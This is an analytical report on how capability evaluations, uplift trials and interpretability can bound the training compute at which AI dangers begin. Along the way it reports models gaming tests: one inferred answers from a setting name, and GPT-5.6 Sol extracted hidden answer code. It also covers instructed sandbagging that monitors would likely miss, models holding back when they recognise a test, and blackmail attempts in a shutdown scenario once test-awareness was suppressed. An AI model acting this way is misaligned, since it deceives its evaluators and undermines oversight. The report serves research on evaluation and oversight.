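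A model fails an evaluation if the testers find a dangerous capability, and passes otherwise. If a model fails, its training compute is an upper bound on onset compute. If it passes, its training compute is probably a lower bound, but the testers may have missed something. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities," because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more.

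Both bounds hold only for the training methods in use at the time. MIRI estimates that these methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, if a model trained with 10^26.7 FLOP passes an evaluation, a year later the result will be evidence only about runs of up to 10^26.2 FLOP.

Progress may now be faster than that. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. If Anthropic's compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for leading language models, and all the extra speed comes from better methods, then its methods would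 improve by about 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. A pass would go out of date about three times as fast. This estimate is rough because it applies industry averages to one company.

### How errors build up

A score can understate what a model can do if the testers don't get its best performance. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. With a simple scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps), the model fixed about 33% of them. With the best public scaffold known to use the same model, it fixed 62.2%.

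Refusals cause a similar problem. One of OpenAI's biology tests asks about practical laboratory knowledge that people rarely write down, and the company treats a score of 80% as a warning sign. Astra scored 63% because it declined to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, so whether Astra crosses the threshold depends on how testers score refusals.

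Scores can also be too high. In another biology test, which OpenAI has since retired, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of the model inferred from the name of a setting on the test computer that only one would.

How much harm a capability would do depends on the defenses in place and on what people can do with the model's help, so we can't infer it from an evaluation score alone, even an accurate one. Trials with human participants measure the second factor more directly.

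The last step is to work out how much compute went into the model. Outsiders often have to estimate this, and they can easily be off by a factor of two. It's also unclear what to count. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI argues that training compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was probably based on GPT-4o and probably took less than 10% more compute to train. Yet with the extra training and longer reasoning before each answer, it scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 48%.

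Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. If testers found a dangerous capability in a small model like this, counting only the small model's training compute would make their upper bound on where danger begins about 1.5 orders of magnitude lower than including the large model's as well. The lower figure is the right one for a treaty that leaves the large model in use, because anyone with access to that model could use it to train another small one.

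### What a pass is worth

In the running example, whose figures are invented, there is a 6.3% chance that danger begins at or below 10^26.7 FLOP. Before any testing, a model trained with that much compute therefore has a 6.3% chance of being dangerous. Suppose 95% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones pass a capability evaluation. In 1,000 such cases, the model would be safe in 937 and dangerous in 63. About 890 of the safe models and 19 of the dangerous ones would pass, so a model that passes has a 2.1% chance (19 out of 909) of being dangerous.

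The other 91 models would fail, but only 44 of them would be dangerous. A model that fails therefore has roughly even odds of being dangerous, and the testers would need further evidence, such as a working attack, before treating the result as a firm upper bound on where danger begins.

The chance that a model is dangerous despite passing depends much more on the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous models that pass, than on the rate of false alarms. If only 80% of safe models passed instead of 95%, that chance would barely change, to 2.4%. If the miss rate fell from 30% to 10%, it would drop to 0.7%.

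To see how this affects the ceiling, suppose the tested model stays locked away, so that harm occurs only if the agency lets developers train and use similar models. The loss from crossing the danger point is 100 units, as before, and the best ceiling without a test is 10^25.16 FLOP.

| Miss rate | Chance of danger after a pass | Best ceiling after a pass | Value of the test (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
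| 80% | 5.3% | 10^25.25 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 3.4% | 10^25.53 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 2.1% | 10^25.87 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.7% | 10^26.70 | 1.1 |
| 0% | 0% | 10^26.70 | 1.7 |

The last column averages over passes and fails. With a miss rate of 30%, a fail would lower the ceiling to about 10^24.1. A test that misses 80% of dangerous models is worth almost nothing, although it would look reassuring to anyone who counted only passes. Once the miss rate is below about 11%, the agency can allow training up to the compute of the tested model after a pass. It shouldn't go further, because even a perfect test gives no information about larger models.

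(The table assumes that the miss rate is the same however far the model is past the danger point. Testers would probably find it easier to catch a model that was far past it, so a pass should count for more against very early danger than it does here.)

Nobody knows the miss rate of any real test for catastrophic capabilities. To measure it, testers would need models they already knew were dangerous. As an approximation, they can give a model a reason to hide an ability and check whether they notice. This matters because a model that recognizes a test might hold back on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and concluded that its monitors probably wouldn't catch this reliably if the model tried it covertly. Since Astra was following instructions, the result doesn't show that it would hold back unasked.

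Deliberate concealment would also limit how much testers could learn from more tests. If two tests each missed 30% of dangerous models independently, passing both would reduce the chance that a model is dangerous to 0.7%. If the same models fooled both tests, the chance would stay at about 2%, as it was after one test. Inspecting a model's internals might reveal capabilities that don't show in its behavior, and so reduce the miss rate.

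### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. METR explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

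The tasks are no longer hard enough to measure recent models well. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it was using in May 2026. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a further problem in June, when METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways and considered none of them robust.

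The choice between the three greatly affects an estimate of onset compute. Suppose danger began at a horizon of 167 hours, an invented threshold equal to about a month of work. Horizons have doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Each year, training compute grows about fivefold and methods become about three times more efficient, a combined 15-fold increase. If better methods and more compute are interchangeable, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 0.4 orders of magnitude of compute.

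| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Implied onset compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 1.5 orders above Sol's compute |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 0.5 orders above |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Below Sol's compute |

The three estimates use the same test runs but differ by more than 1.5 orders of magnitude, which is the standard deviation in the running example. METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other scores OpenAI had shared, so its own measurement did little to change its expectations.

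Besides cheating, the human times are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in these times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about half an order of magnitude of compute by the same conversion. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. METR's data may therefore be a better guide to how fast a ceiling should fall each year than to where it should start.

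Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, so a single conversion rate like the one above can't be right across the whole range.

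The horizon may also be a poor measure of how well models do the kind of work that matters. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs, and that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models completing much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, estimates of onset compute based on benchmarks are too low. But an agency would also need to know what a determined attacker could do, and data on everyday office work may not show that.

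In a November 2026 METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so these results suggest that the models METR tested could not yet fully automate AI research, one of the capabilities that worry MIRI.

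### The UK's simulated network attack

Evaluators can link a score to harm directly by simulating the harmful act. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulation called "The Last Ones," in which an attacker needs 32 steps to take over a company's network. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

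The result shows how easily a short test could miss a capability. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, three attempts will all fail in about a third of cases, and testers looking only for a completed attack would record a pass. Ten attempts would all fail only 3% of the time. A test could also miss a capability by limiting how much the model can do in each attempt. AISI let the model process up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit, so a tester who set a lower limit might have found nothing alarming.

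The Decoder reported that AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference from the earlier version's result could be due to chance. The newer version also completed AISI's other simulation, an attack on industrial equipment, which the earlier version had failed to complete. AISI expects undefended simulations like these to become so easy that they no longer distinguish between the strongest models, and it plans to test models in defended simulations.

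A completed attack is still weak evidence of danger to a well-defended company. The simulated network had no defenders and much less security software than real networks often have, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The test therefore gives an upper bound on the onset compute for attacking small, weakly defended networks, but not for attacking well-defended ones.

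### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI has announced that a model failed a test for a more serious capability. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets two levels for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

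OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In August 2026, it said that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was not yet finished. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that Astra was the first of the company's models to reach Critical.

Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside web browsers, is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of these flaws from its training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this test and found two previously unknown flaws.

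The strongest evidence came from real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and the source code but no ideas of their own. It broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

The security company Irregular got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, so classifying a model takes some judgment about how many are enough. A cautious company may also apply such a label early, which is sensible for deciding on safeguards but makes the upper bound on onset compute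 less certain.

If OpenAI's classification is right, reaching Critical cyber capability with 2026 methods takes no more training compute than Astra used. But the system card doesn't say how much that was. If outsiders estimated it at 10^27 FLOP, within a factor of three (both figures are invented), the upper bound could be anywhere from 10^26.5 to 10^27.5 FLOP. An agency can't use the finding to set a ceiling without the actual figure, so disclosing it would have value even if nobody ran another test.

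We can take Sol's compute as the lower bound and conclude that danger begins between the two models only if OpenAI trained both with the same methods. Astra's advantage may come from better training data or more reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Astra may have used no more compute than Sol. In that case, the danger point for the newer methods could be well below Sol's compute.

If a fail made the agency in the running example certain that danger begins at or below 10^26.7 FLOP, its best ceiling would fall from 10^25.16 to 10^23.78 FLOP. The ceiling would have to be that far below the tested model's compute because a fail doesn't show how far past the danger point the model is.

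The same model can reach a danger threshold in one area but not in another. OpenAI rated Astra below its High level for AI self-improvement. In one of the tests, Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from the company's research that had taken researchers hours or days to fix, which OpenAI judged was not enough. The company treated Astra as High in biology, meaning it might help novices create known threats, but not as Critical. Astra's training compute is therefore an upper bound on the compute at which the danger of cyberattacks begins, and probably a lower bound for automated AI research. A treaty aimed at superintelligence would depend more on the bound for AI research.

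OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement, with safeguards it considered sufficient, including limits on who could use the model's most advanced cyber capabilities. Reaching the danger point doesn't have to lead to disaster if the developer can control access. But a ceiling on training compute must also cover developers who would use the same amount without such precautions.

### Predicting capability before training

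Testers can only evaluate models that exist, while an agency wants to stop dangerous ones before anyone trains them. Some researchers therefore try to predict test scores from compute. Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. The simplest fit an S-shaped curve relating a benchmark score to either the logarithm of training compute or the model's release date. The others first predict a general measure of ability, then use that to predict the score. This measure is either Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or a common factor that accounts for most of the differences between models across benchmarks.

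They fitted each method to older models and used it to predict newer ones. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the common factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

An error of 12 percentage points on a test can mean a small or large error in compute, depending on the score. Suppose, for illustration, that the score rises from 10% to 90% over two orders of magnitude of compute. Near a score of 50%, an error of 12 points corresponds to only 0.2 orders of magnitude. At a score of 5%, the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 17%. If it were 17%, the model would be about 0.6 orders of magnitude further along the curve, while if it were 0%, there would be no limit on how far back the model might be. Researchers who want to predict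 a dangerous capability well before it arrives have to work from low scores like these.

The errors would probably be larger over longer periods. Some of the tests by Pimpale and colleagues covered only two months, and there were few leading models to test on. Their compute figures also left out post-training and any extra compute a model uses while answering. In early 2025, they expected AI to match experts at research engineering around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

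Release date gave the best predictions, probably because it reflects both growing compute and improving methods. But a date-based forecast doesn't help in choosing a ceiling, because it doesn't indicate how much compute a capability requires. It would also stop working once a ceiling came into force, since compute would no longer grow from year to year. Pimpale and colleagues had to use dates for their final forecasts because developers no longer publish the compute of most leading models. An agency could avoid this problem by training its own series of models below the ceiling and recording the exact compute of each. For the most dangerous capabilities, however, it would be extrapolating from scores near zero.

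## How much do studies of human uplift reveal?

Capability evaluations test a model by itself, but some dangers, such as biological weapons, also depend on whether someone can use the model to do what they couldn't have done without it. A model that answers expert questions can still be little help to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or can't carry out the instructions. Uplift studies can show whether a model helps the people using it.

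### Choosing the groups and the task

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model. If people chose for themselves, the most skilled or eager might choose the model, and researchers couldn't separate the model's effect from the effect of skill or eagerness. Researchers often report uplift as a ratio, the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. An uplift of 2 means that the success rate is twice as high with the model.

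The uplift a trial measures depends on what its control group can use. Biology trials usually allow the control group to use the internet, because an attacker could use it too. For judging a compute ceiling, people with access to existing models might be a better control group. An agreement like MIRI's would leave those models in use, so it could prevent only the additional uplift from newer ones.

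The task matters at least as much. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with large language models (LLMs) were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Yet the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not drawing on the models' full abilities.

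Written answers are a long way from a working experiment. A laboratory trial with some of the same models had a very different result.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block some biology questions. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

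The researchers' main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. They registered it in advance, which stopped them from picking a flattering one later.

| Completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Median forecast | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

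Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

Other results were more favorable to AI. On one core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

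The researchers also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses much more of the data than the main outcome does, but the researchers turned to it only after seeing how few people had finished. It also describes single tasks, and small uplifts on several tasks could add up to a larger one for somebody who has to complete them all.

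### Why a null result is not proof of safety

A null result is one with no statistically significant difference between the groups. It can mean that the model makes no difference, or that the study was too small to detect one.

A rough calculation shows how much room this trial leaves. Suppose the uplift on a typical task has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The natural logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.30 and 0.96, so the curve has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.32. An uplift of 2 has a logarithm of 0.69, which is 1.12 standard deviations above the mean. The probability that the true uplift is greater than 2 is therefore about 13%. (As a check, the same curve gives an 85% chance that AI helps at all, close to the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues report.)

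A study's power is its chance of finding a real effect of a given size. If the success rate is p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, a trial with 80% power and the usual 5% significance level needs about this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 430 people per group, more than five times as many as each group in the trial had. A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and is the kind Hong and colleagues used, would still need about 340. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% would take only 46 per group, so the trial had a good chance of finding an effect that large.

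The study had planned for much higher success rates. Detecting a doubling from 20% to 40% takes about 80 people per group. Given the internet group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success if there was one.

Easier tasks or a longer trial would raise success rates and therefore statistical power, though easier tasks would be less like the real danger. A larger trial is affordable. One of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), puts the cost of this trial at $1.9 million. At the same average cost per person, a trial with 430 people in each group would cost about $11 million, but it should cost less because most of the original cost was fixed. According to the same account, finding people who can run such studies is harder than funding them. This trial occupied four people full time for over a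 year.

A larger trial would still leave some doubts. The novices had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Someone with months to practice might get more out of the same models. Within the trial, though, people who used AI more did no better on the only task that enough people finished to allow a comparison.

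The trial also assigned everyone to attempt the work. Outside the trial, AI might do harm by persuading more people that they could do it, even if each attempt was no more likely to succeed. A slightly larger share of the AI group started the tasks, which is weak evidence for this worry.

Novices may be the wrong people to study. People who already have laboratory skills need less help to become dangerous, so the first harmful uplift might go to experts. According to METR's account, trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

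### Results that go out of date

Participants finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Four frontier models came out during the trial, and participants got access to two of them. A developer usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so METR's account suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are still reliable.

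A later analysis suggests that newer models would help more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks. They focused on a planning decision that people make at a computer before starting one of the core tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people as having made this decision correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

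According to the notebooks, only 29 people followed a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implies. Many of the people with unworkable plans had received wrong advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Better advice can't supply manual skill, but a lack of manual skill didn't cause the unworkable plans.

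As of December 2026, no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw laboratory data and includes results for GPT-6 Astra. It tests models without human participants, so the link that the 2025 trial examined is still untested for the newest models.

### Trials with software developers

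Uplift studies of programmers are older and more numerous. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 96 Google engineers to do the same complex task with or without AI features. The engineers with AI took about 21% less time, although the confidence interval was wide.

METR's first trial found the opposite. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers doing 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether AI could be used on each task. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, so developers' own impressions are clearly poor evidence of how much AI helps them. The two trials differ in the tools, the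 tasks and the people, so both could be right.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, but AI had become so popular that the trial was hard to run. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect. METR thinks the real speed-up is likely to be larger, since the missing people and tasks were probably the ones AI helps most.

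This problem will get worse as models improve, because fewer people will be willing to work without them.

Surveys avoid the problem but depend on people's impressions. In spring 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value because AI leads people to take on tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building a dashboard for their data. METR's staff, who knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

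METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that solves the recruitment problem by giving every participant AI. Participants used one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and had eight working hours to speed up an AI training program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used 2026 models and compared a newer model with an older one, which is the comparison needed to evaluate a treaty that leaves old models in use. But it covers a single task with an easily measured result, and METR published it as a research note, with less review than its full studies.

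### From faster staff to automated research

A speed-up among researchers is weak evidence about when AI could do research without them. Suppose AI did a share s of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. The speed-up would be:

Speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

A speed-up of 1.8 corresponds to AI doing 44% of the work, and even a tenfold speed-up leaves 10% to people. The remaining work may also be the hardest to automate. An agency that saw staff working twice as fast therefore couldn't conclude that AI was halfway to full automation, or how much more compute full automation would need.

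Data on separate kinds of work are more useful than average speed-ups, which depend heavily on the work that AI does well. Full automation also requires AI to do the work it now does badly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those in writing code for the systems that run finished models.

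Some work now addresses the missing step from AI's effect on staff to its effect on a company's overall progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's November study of Anthropic concluded that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration in the test scores of Anthropic's models. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas gives METR's figure as 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and cautions that it compares rates of progress on tests, not the time saved by each team. Changes in data, methods and organization during the same period make AI's share hard to isolate.

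If AI does speed up research, the training compute at which each danger begins will fall faster. If AI doubled the rate at which MIRI estimates methods improve, the compute ceiling would have to fall by 0.95 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.48. Developer trials are therefore more directly relevant to how quickly to lower a ceiling than to how much training compute it takes for automated research to begin.

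### How far one study could move the estimate

Suppose the running example, whose figures are invented, is about the danger from novices using AI in biology, and a model counts as dangerous once it doubles a novice's odds of completing the core tasks. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 10^26.18. Before any trial, the chance in the example that danger begins at or below that level is 3.0%, and the best ceiling is 10^25.16 FLOP.

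The power of a trial is one minus its miss rate, so the method for capability evaluations applies here too. The table below assumes that 5% of trials with a safe model find uplift by chance. As before, it also assumes that harm occurs only if the agency then allows similar models.

| Power | Chance of danger after a null result | Best ceiling after a null result | Best ceiling after a positive result | Value of the trial (units) |
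|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 2.0% | 10^25.39 | 10^24.22 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.6% | 10^26.18 | 10^23.94 | 0.75 |

A null result from a trial as weak as the real one would justify raising the ceiling by less than a quarter of an order of magnitude. The stronger trial is worth about five times as much as the weak one, but its null result would soon go out of date as methods improve. At the rate of improvement MIRI estimates, it would support a ceiling no higher than about 10^25.5 by December 2026.

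These figures account only for chance variation in who succeeds. If participants couldn't get the best out of the models, the real miss rate was higher than 64% and the null result is even weaker evidence. A positive result would also be ambiguous, because participants could switch between models and nobody would know which one had helped.

Forecasters' reactions give a rough check on the size of the change. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biologists, biosecurity experts and people with a strong forecasting record. They asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the trial's result. The median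 forecaster put the risk at 0.7% if a later trial were to find that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

If the probability of danger at each low level of compute changed in the same proportions, the best ceiling would rise by about 0.25 orders of magnitude after the real result and fall by about 0.47 after the imagined one. The 0.25 figure is close to the table's. The effect on views about AI may have been larger, since part of the outbreak risk comes from laboratory accidents unrelated to AI.

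The forecasts also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues had shown respondents each other's predictions as well as the trial's result, so respondents may have converged partly out of conformity, and an agency shouldn't treat all of their agreement as knowledge.

None of this applies to superintelligence or automated AI research, which could emerge at levels of training compute orders of magnitude above or below the level at which models start helping novices in biology. A single compute ceiling meant to prevent all three dangers would have to stay below the lowest of these levels. Evidence that novices gain little from a model would therefore justify a higher ceiling only if biology was the danger keeping it low.

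## What could interpretability add?

Capability evaluations and uplift studies rely on a model's outputs, so a dangerous model can pass if the tests don't bring out its abilities. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internals, could lower the miss rate by revealing those abilities. It could also explain how a capability arises, which might let researchers predict what larger models will be able to do.

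Interpretability can also help developers correct dangerous models. This makes crossing the danger point less harmful or moves that point to a higher level of compute. Because it doesn't show where the danger point is, an agency should count this benefit separately from anything that improves the estimate.

### Catching models that pass the tests

In the running example, whose figures are invented, a model trained with 10^26.7 FLOP that passes an evaluation with a 30% miss rate still has a 2.1% chance of being dangerous. Suppose researchers then inspect the model's internals with a method that catches five out of six dangerous models that pass the evaluation. Only 5% of dangerous models would pass both checks, and the chance that a model that passed both is dangerous would fall to 0.35%.

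| Share of test-passing dangerous models that inspection catches | Combined miss rate | Chance of danger after passing both | Best ceiling after passing both | Value of the checks (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.1% | 10^25.87 | 0.5 |
| One fifth | 24% | 1.7% | 10^26.04 | 0.6 |
| Half | 15% | 1.0% | 10^26.41 | 0.9 |
| Five sixths | 5% | 0.35% | 10^26.70 | 1.4 |

The table assumes that the two checks together still wrongly fail only 5% of safe models. Adding the best inspection in the table would then let the agency permit nearly seven times as much compute after a pass as it could with the evaluation alone.

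The two checks are worth slightly more together than the sum of their separate values. An inspection that missed one in six dangerous models would be worth 0.8 units by itself, and the evaluation is worth 0.5, but the pair is worth 1.4. This depends on the checks missing different models. If every dangerous model that passed the inspection also passed the evaluation, the pair would be worth only 0.8, the same as the inspection alone.

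Interpretability is likely to miss some of the same dangerous abilities that evaluations miss, because researchers usually inspect a model while it works on a task. If evaluators never choose a task that calls for a dangerous ability, the researchers inspecting the model may not see it either.

### Reading words a model doesn't write

Researchers at Anthropic have developed a way to read some of a model's intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state after each layer is a long list of numbers. For each layer, the researchers calculated:

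J = average of (∂ final state / ∂ state at this layer)

The derivative measures how much a small change in the state at that layer changes the final state, which the model uses to predict its next word. The researchers averaged the derivative across a thousand samples of text and across later positions in each sample. The average keeps only a state's general tendency to lead to certain words, immediately or later in the text. Multiplying a state by J and converting the result into a score for each word in the model's vocabulary gives a readable, ranked list of words.

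Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example. When the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the list, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant," the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, so the pattern was part of how the model reached its answer. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an openly available model.

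Gurnee and colleagues used the lens in a test that tempts a model to commit blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, receives information that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Testers would normally conclude from this, with 95% confidence, that it attempts blackmail in less than 1.7% of runs.

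But "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything. The researchers suppressed the patterns for 28 such words and word fragments and reran the test. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

The ordinary test had therefore missed something, but it's hard to say how much, because the researchers had altered the model and even then it usually refused on ethical grounds. The result also concerns what the model is willing to do, whereas a compute ceiling depends mainly on what models can do. Sonnet 4.5 could presumably have written a threatening email all along, so the experiment doesn't show that the lens can find a hidden ability, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network.

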